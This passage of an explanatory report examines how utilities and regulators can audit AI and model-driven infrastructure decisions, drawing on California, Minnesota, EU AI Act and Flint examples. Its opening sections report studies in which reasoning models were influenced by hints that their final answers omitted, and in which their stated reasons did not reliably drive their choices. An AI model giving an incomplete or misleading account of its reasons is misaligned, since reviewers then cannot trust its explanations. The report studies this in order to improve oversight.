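Young also counted keywords, a rougher method, and found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A utility that saves only the answer would lose most of this evidence, so it should also save the reasoning text. Before signing a contract, it should check whether the vendor provides that text, because some show customers only a summary or nothing.

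The percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly double the earlier 39. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging method or an updated model could explain the gap. A second method of judging Young's data raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. Some of the switches may also have been chance, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. But by every estimate, the text omits something that influenced the answer in a substantial share of cases, and a reviewer cannot tell from the text which cases those are.

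### Testing a stated reason

A reviewer can sometimes test a written reason directly. Suppose a model rejects segment K and gives the reason that "the file gives no expected date for the federal permit". The reviewer can add a date to the file and ask again. If the model still rejects K, the missing date was probably not the deciding reason.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested six fairly small open models that chose between people or films described in short profiles. When a model said that a rejected option lacked some fact, Rastogi inserted a sentence with that fact. As a control, Rastogi inserted an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In the main test, among cases where only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant sentence 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one.

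So the stated reasons had some effect on the choice, but the effect did not hold up for three other models or when the same models had six options. In the six-option test, an irrelevant sentence also changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned. A utility that uses this test therefore needs the control sentence too, since almost any edit to K's file could change the answer.

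An even simpler check is for a planner to open the profile and look for the fact that the model called missing. The profile did contain that fact in about 32 percent of the specific rejections.

Asking a model for a reason can affect its result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which models predicted less accurately when the prompt asked for an explanation. It also notes that the explanation can vary between runs on the same input, so one run's reason is not definitive. The log should therefore show whether the original prompt asked for a reason or the request came afterwards.

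### What the text is still good for

Mayne and colleagues argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about models' explanations, because most earlier tests were designed to catch models failing. They tested whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. A model made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then guessed its answer in a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation.

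For example, if the guesses are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the explanation removes a quarter of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the errors. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger.

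In 5 to 15 percent of cases, however, the explanation led all five guessers to the wrong answer. For GPT-5.2 the rate was 7.7 percent. If a utility had 40 such explanations in its files, about three would mislead nearly everyone who read them. These results may not hold for the newer models that vendors have since released.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because an explanation can be useful on average and still be wrong in the case under dispute. A reviewer can learn more from what the text includes than from what it omits. If the reasoning mentions the chief engineer's preference, the reviewer can follow that lead. If it doesn't, the preference may still have affected the answer, and the reviewer has to remove the engineer's note from the prompt and ask again to find out. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who similarly argue that reasoning text can be very informative for monitoring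 even when it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

A utility can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from each project's documents, such as the permit date, pole ages and road access, with a link to the page for each fact. An ordinary formula could then rank the projects. A planner can check an extracted date against the page and see from the formula why one project ranked first.

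### Minnesota's rules for its own staff

Regulators have the same problem when their staff use these tools to read a case. The Minnesota PUC's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in force since 15 September 2025, covers everyone who works at the state's utilities commission. The commission may rely only on information in a case's official record, and the policy mainly addresses the risk that a chatbot with web search could bring in outside facts that no party has had a chance to answer.

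Staff must therefore use a closed "container" for any work on a particular case. The policy's example is a notebook in Google's NotebookLM that holds only documents filed in that case. Staff may use web search tools for general background but must keep those searches separate from the container. If anyone considers outside information for more than background, it should go into the record.

Under the policy, a briefing paper should also include a short statement of how staff used AI and how they checked the result if that use could distort the record or lose nuance. One sample statement covers a summary of comments and another covers a draft list of issues, both of which could affect what commissioners pay attention to. Staff must check every AI-generated statement against the original filing, and the lead analyst must read every comment in full. Commissioners may not share AI output with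 each other, and staff who want to send it to several commissioners should file it in the record first.

The container is a sensible way to control what the model reads. It doesn't control the influence of the model's training, which the policy acknowledges, or of the order in which staff upload the documents. Staff are also not allowed to upload trade secrets or other non-public data to any AI system. In a dispute over a confidential risk model, the AI summary would cover only the public part of the case, and its reader would need to know that.

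The policy generally doesn't require staff to put output from a container in the record, on the grounds that it adds no new information. But a summary can change what a reader notices by giving one party's objection a paragraph and another's half a line. The policy relies on the analyst to catch this, which will work if the analyst has read everything. It warns staff that their prompts may be open to public data requests but doesn't tell them to save those prompts, and its sample disclosures don't name the model or its version. The commission could close most of that gap by having staff attach the prompt, the model's name and the list of uploaded documents to each disclosure.

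## Who can see the record, and for how long

Even if a utility saves every score, prompt and override, people living beside a power line may still be unable to find out how a decision was made, either because they have no right to see the records or because the company has already deleted them. California partly addressed the access problem in the 1980s with a law that gave a utility's opponents in a hearing access to its computer models.

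### California's rules for models in testimony

Section 1822 of California's Public Utilities Code applies to any computer model that is the basis for testimony or an exhibit before the state's utilities commission. The commission and the parties must be able to use and check the model as far as they need to for cross-examination or rebuttal. They also get reasonable access to the databases behind the testimony, and the testimony must list all the model's equations and assumptions. Section 1821 defines a computer model as a computer program, so the law covers both a spreadsheet and a language model that ranks projects. The list of equations is more useful for PG&E's top-level formula, which fits on one line, than for an XGBoost model, whose equations are a large collection of decision trees. A reader would learn very little from a printout of all those trees.

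Rule 10.3 of the California Public Utilities Commission sets out what a party that relies on a model must give other parties on request.

| Part of the decision trail | What Rule 10.3 provides |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The source of all input data, and the complete input file the company used |
| Model version | A manual that explains the model's logic, and a duty to keep an unmodified copy during the case |
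| Options | Those in the input file, but not a line that a planner struck out earlier |
| Scores | The output files the company relied on |
| Uncertainty | Whatever the model produced, which may be nothing |
| Steps after the model | A description of any processing of the output, such as dividing risk by miles |
| Human changes and reasons | Nothing specific |

Southern California Edison proposed the words "relied on." The California Public Utilities Commission's *Opinion Adopting Rules Regarding Access to Computer Models* (1990) accepted them so that companies would not have to file superfluous output, and added that a party could still request other output files through an ordinary data request. If a planner ran the model three times and used one result, the other two runs will be disclosed only if somebody thinks to ask for them.

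Data requests also fill some of the other gaps, because they can cover almost anything relevant to the case, though a company can only hand over what it kept. TURN used them to get PG&E's ratios for the measures the utility had rejected.

Running the model is harder than getting the files. Under Rule 10.4, a party must explain in writing why it wants access and how the request relates to its interest in the case. The company replies within five business days with an estimated completion date and chooses how to run the model. It can run the model itself, let the other party run it on that party's own computer, or have an outside computer service run it.

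A cautious company will probably run the model itself. The intervenor then has to tell its opponent what it is testing, for example whether segment A overtakes segment B when the weight on deaths doubles, and the company can prepare its witness for that question. The company also doesn't have to modify its model for a request, so it could refuse this run if the weight is in the program code. A commission could prevent such refusals by requiring companies to keep all weights and settings in an input file.

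### What the California rules leave out

The rules cover only models that support testimony. The California Public Utilities Commission (1988) emphasised this limit when it revised its first draft. Section 585 of the code, which gives the commission its own access to models in rate cases, has the same limit. PG&E's dispute over gas pipes shows the effect. If a company bases its yearly mileage on the pace the commission approved last time, no model supports that testimony, and section 1822 does not give access to the model used to decide which streets come first. A storm-repair optimiser could run for years without supporting any testimony, and so remain outside the rules.

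Only parties to a case have these rights. The residents of Mill Street, whose water main burst and flooded the school, would have to join a proceeding first, and there may be none open when they want to ask.

The code defines "verify" as assessing how far a model "mimics reality". The older version of the commission's rules listed possible checks, such as checking the accuracy of the data entry and testing how much the output changes when the inputs change. Those checks matter, but a model could predict every fire correctly and still have no influence on where PG&E digs, so verification would not have explained why it buried 145 miles of line in the bottom tenth of risk.

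### Europe's logs

The record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. It specifies the log's minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the matching input and the people who verified the result. Article 12 sets no such minimum for a utility's model, so an activity log of start times and errors might be enough.

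Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only the logs that the provider or user controls, and a utility may not control them if its vendor runs the software. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, which would help a reviewer understand the model but would not contain the score of a particular pipe.

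None of this applies to utilities yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, only one of which had been published by that update. According to the law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026), systems already in use when the rules take effect stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. A private water company that installs a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for many years without these duties. It is unclear whether retraining the tool every year would count as a significant change.

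Many ranking tools may never qualify as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a utility's system qualifies only if it is a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the physical integrity of the network, and the government has designated the utility as critical. Tools that optimise cost or efficiency do not qualify.

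The draft is less clear about maintenance. It includes a system that detects whether parts are worn and may need replacing, but excludes one that predicts maintenance needs for gas pipelines, because separate safety systems keep working without it. A model that ranks water mains for replacement resembles both. The company would have a good argument that its model is closer to the gas example, since the ranking only shapes a budget. The opposing argument is that a buried main often has no separate safety system to prevent a burst. Residents could also struggle to find out whether the company has critical status, which the draft does not require it to disclose even to its AI supplier.

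Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It excludes critical infrastructure, and the 2026 amendment kept that exclusion. Even without the exclusion, a family living beside a pipe that the utility had not replaced would still have to argue that ranking the pipes was a decision about them. California's older law gives outsiders more, but only if they are parties to a case and the company has based testimony on the model.

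### Forty years of payments

Rule 10.3 requires parties to keep unmodified copies of their models and databases until 90 days after the commission's last order in the case, as long as their case still depends on them. The commission refused a telephone company's 1990 request to exempt large databases that change constantly. The rule works well for the length of a hearing, but customers pay for a buried line over several decades (40 years for segment A in the invented timeline below).

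| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | The model ranks segment A |
| 15 July 2027 | A six-month retention period for logs ends |
| June 2028 | The company asks the commission for the money |
| 3 December 2029 | The commission issues its last order |
| 3 March 2030 | California's 90 days end |
| 2031 | Crews finish burying the line |
| 2071 | Customers make the last payment |

Neither rule requires a company to delete anything. But in this case a utility could comply with California's rule and still delete the model 41 years before the last payment. A log kept for only six months would be gone before the rate case.

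At the storage price given earlier, keeping a full 130-gigabyte planning record for 40 years would cost about $1,250, not counting the staff time needed to keep the files readable.

A company should keep the records for the whole list of projects it considered for as long as customers are paying for anything on it. If a regulator tied each record's retention to customer payments for that project, the records of rejected projects would have no retention period. For example, customers don't pay for segment K, which a planner left out because of a federal permit, but the people beside it are the most likely to ask questions after a fire.

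### What one outsider found in a public file

Federal rules required water systems to publish, by October 2024, the material of each service line, the pipe that connects a building to the main. A utility may use a predictive model to identify the material instead of digging. New York State's public inventory lists the recorded material for each address and the method used to identify it. Sohail (2026) examined all 153 localities that had used a model for at least 100 addresses in *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification*.

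In 75 of them, the model's entries all gave the same material. That could be correct in a town of new houses. In 68 cases, the town's own inspections either agreed or were too few to tell. In the other seven, crews had found lead nearby, though in one, Troy, the difference could easily be chance. Five of the seven are the boroughs of New York City. The city's file attributes its entries for 43,215 addresses to a model and lists every one as "Known Other", meaning an unspecified material other than lead. Where crews dug or inspected, they found lead at 8 to 10 percent of addresses.

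The model's buildings have a median construction year of 1984, while those the crews checked date from around 1930. Sohail estimates that this age difference explains about a third of the gap, and that roughly 1,150 to 1,450 of the addresses have lead pipes. The state allows the label "Known Other" where records show construction after the mid-1980s lead ban, but by direct count 7,782 of these addresses are in buildings from before 1940, and none has an installation date on file.

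Sohail couldn't determine what the model did. It may have made wrong predictions with high confidence. The city may have sent crews to every doubtful address and credited the model only with the ones it cleared, which would be sensible. Or the reporting software may have discarded the model's uncertainty estimates. The published file would look the same in each case. The state's guidance says a utility should supply a confidence interval, and publishing one for each address would have helped to tell these cases apart.

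Sohail also needed an old copy of the file, because the current one could not show which of two matching entries came first. Each address has a pipe on the public side and another on the customer's side, and in the August 2026 file the two entries always matched in New York City. A June 2025 copy saved by the Internet Archive had no public-side entries for the city. Someone had later filled them in from the customer side, so a prediction about one pipe became the record for another.

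### Reasons to withhold, and what can be done about them

Vendors want to protect trade secrets. In 1990 the software supplier Power Technologies asked the California commission to make parties sign a confidentiality agreement before they saw a model. The commission refused, relying on an earlier ruling that such agreements gave a vendor that was not a party "an inappropriate amount of control" over the evidence. The utility has to ask for protection itself. The commission also pointed out that it had struck testimony that a company based on facts it could not disclose even under a protective order.

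That threat is weaker when every company depends on the same vendor. All six of California's investor-owned electric utilities use Technosylva's fire-spread model, according to the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Recommendations to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety* (2025). The board cites a study in which the model's predictions of how fast fires spread were off by 47 percent on average, or 37 percent after an adjustment for California's trees. The board's staff have not evaluated the model. If the commission struck all the testimony that depended on Technosylva, it would have little evidence left for judging the companies' wildfire spending.

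Grid security is a stronger reason for withholding some records than others. Relay settings and diagrams of which substation supplies a hospital would help an attacker. A map of where a fire would kill the most people could also help an arsonist. But anyone can see an overhead line from the road, and PG&E's public wildfire plans already list its top-ranked segments. That makes it hard to justify hiding a segment's rank, or the reason a planner changed it.

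Customer privacy matters most when a utility makes decisions about individual households. If a city replaces one family's pipe first because somebody there is pregnant, publishing the reason for each address reveals the pregnancy to the neighbors. According to the 1990 decision, Edison could best protect customers' records by not basing testimony on them, but that does not help a city that needs to put pregnant women first. The city could give each household its own reason in full and publish only the number of homes chosen for each reason.

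A protective order lets named people see confidential material if they promise not to repeat it. This means a town's expert could learn why the town's line lost but be unable to tell the town. Sealed evidence can also obstruct an appeal, because the commission has to explain its findings well enough for a court to review them and for the losing party to understand why it lost. An order should therefore seal only particular items, such as a vendor's code, and leave the scores and reasons open.

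Summaries are readable, but the company that writes them can leave out embarrassing information. A reviewer who has seen the sealed record could check a summary before anyone files it.

In a supervised run, an outsider watches the company's staff run the model, so the code stays private. The outsider still has to know what to ask and has to ask it in front of an opponent. Commission staff could collect requests from all the parties and submit them without names. The parties would then not have to ask in front of an opponent, but they would still have to know what to ask.

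Independent reviewers can see the whole record without publishing it. The public then has to trust them, even though the company often pays them or defines their task. E3's review of PG&E's model, for example, left out the fire simulations. Public bodies have fewer conflicts of interest but less money. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board wrote that its staff lacked the resources to independently review how well the utilities' safety measures work. A commission that orders an outside review should set the scope itself and publish a list of what the reviewer did not examine.

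### Flint, Michigan

Residents' lawyers made the city of Flint go back to a model it had set aside. The city changed its water source in April 2014 without treating the new water properly. The pipes corroded, and residents drank water with high levels of lead for nearly two years. Officials then had to replace the lead and galvanised steel service lines without knowing where they were. Their records included more than 100,000 handwritten index cards found in a basement.

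A team based at the University of Michigan built a model that estimated the material of each home's pipes from property data, water tests, the old records and the results of every new dig. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) report in *ActiveRemediation* that it flagged 97 percent of the hazardous lines. The model would score a randomly chosen hazardous home higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 92 percent of the time.

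| Homes checked | How officials chose them | Homes | Hazardous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, early 2016 | High lead readings, pregnant women, young children | 36 | 33 | 92% |
| First 171 digs of the next phase, autumn 2016 | The same, plus veterans and elderly people | 171 | 165 | 96% |
| All homes to September 2017 | A mixture, including checks meant to improve the model | 6,506 | 4,419 | 68% |

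The two highest rates came from risk factors rather than the model, so they do not measure how well it worked. The lower rate in 2017 is not a fair test of the model either, because some checks were done for learning and officials did not follow the model for every replacement.

In 2018 the city stopped using the model, and a new contractor dug across whole areas. The Atlantic reported in January 2019 that crews had checked 10,531 properties in 2018 and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or 15 percent. Some decline in that rate was likely even with the model, because crews had already dealt with many of the worst homes.

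The hit rate matters because contractors received $5,000 for a replacement and about half that for a hole that revealed only copper. If h is the hit rate, and every check is a full dig, the cost of each hazardous line removed is

5,000 + 2,500 × (1 − h) ÷ h

This gives $5,104 at 96 percent, $6,176 at 68 percent and $19,167 at 15 percent. With a fixed budget, a city that digs in the wrong places leaves lead in the ground for longer.

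A 2017 court settlement already required Flint to target the homes most likely to have lead or steel pipes. The plaintiffs were Melissa Mays, a resident, a group of local pastors, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). They said the city was not doing this. In NRDC's *Flint Misleads Residents on Its Progress Toward Safe Drinking Water*, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers said the agreement required the city "to get the lead pipes out, not just dig holes".

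The parties amended the agreement in early 2019. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* reports that the city had to use the model again, and Informed Infrastructure's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* puts the new priority list at up to 5,200 addresses. The court ordered the city to finish these homes by 1 January 2020 before it dug anywhere else. The settlement already covered all of the estimated 28,400 eligible homes, so the ranking determined only the order of replacement. This coverage matters because the model missed about 3 percent of hazardous lines, which would be 600 homes if the city had 20,000 such lines. NRDC's *Legal Battle to Remove Flint’s Lead Pipes is Officially Closed* says the plaintiffs went back to court six times in six years.

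Residents could see the researchers' predictions of lead in the water through a public app and website called MyWater-Flint, according to *A Data Science Approach to Understanding Residential Water Contamination in Flint* (2017). The paper found that a home's risk depended on more than its service line, so a family couldn't learn from a prediction about water what its pipe was made of or when a crew would come.

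The old city records were not much help either. Crews checked 1,489 homes listed as copper and found copper throughout in only 1,115. They also found copper throughout in 24 of 84 homes listed as lead. The homes were not a random sample, but families whose cards listed copper had good reason to doubt it.

It was even harder to explain why crews dug at one home and not the one next door. Under the researchers' method, crews went to some homes because they probably had lead, and to others partly at random so that the model could learn from the results. Both are good reasons, but a neighbour can't tell which one applied. To explain the choice, the record for each address would need to include the model's estimate at the time, whether the check was for replacement or learning, and any change officials made to the list.

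### Who pays for somebody to read it

Two national organisations backed the Flint plaintiffs, but most communities have no such support. In California, access is free. Section 1822 allowed the commission to set a charge for access to a model, but in 1990 the commission saw no need for one and declined to make intervenors pay vendors' extra licence fees. Hiring somebody who can understand the files is expensive. Sohail had to work out, for example, that New York City lists each address twice and that some of the state's column descriptions are attached to the wrong column. An expert who spends 200 hours on a risk model at $300 an hour costs $60,000.

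California also has a programme for this, in sections 1801 to 1812 of the Public Utilities Code. A customer, or a group that represents customers, can recover reasonable fees for lawyers and experts if they contributed substantially to the commission's decision and would otherwise face significant financial hardship. The customer or group must give notice early in the case and file a claim after the final decision. The utility pays the claim and recovers the money from its customers, who also pay for the utility's own experts. A claim of $60,000 is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $932 million PG&E requested to bury lines.

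A small group may still be unable to use the programme, because it has to pay its expert for a year or more before it learns whether it will get the money back. The requirement to make a substantial contribution also discourages routine checking. If an expert replays the ranking, reads the overrides and finds everything in order, the review may not have changed the commission's decision, so the group may not get paid. A commission could avoid this by awarding modest grants before a case starts, on condition that the reviewer publishes the result whatever it is. Michigan already gives consumer groups grants in advance, from a fund that utilities pay into.

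Groups that represent customers in general may also oppose what a particular community wants. TURN asked the commission to approve no money for burying lines in 2027, which would keep customers' bills lower. The people beside segment K want their line buried and would need their own expert.
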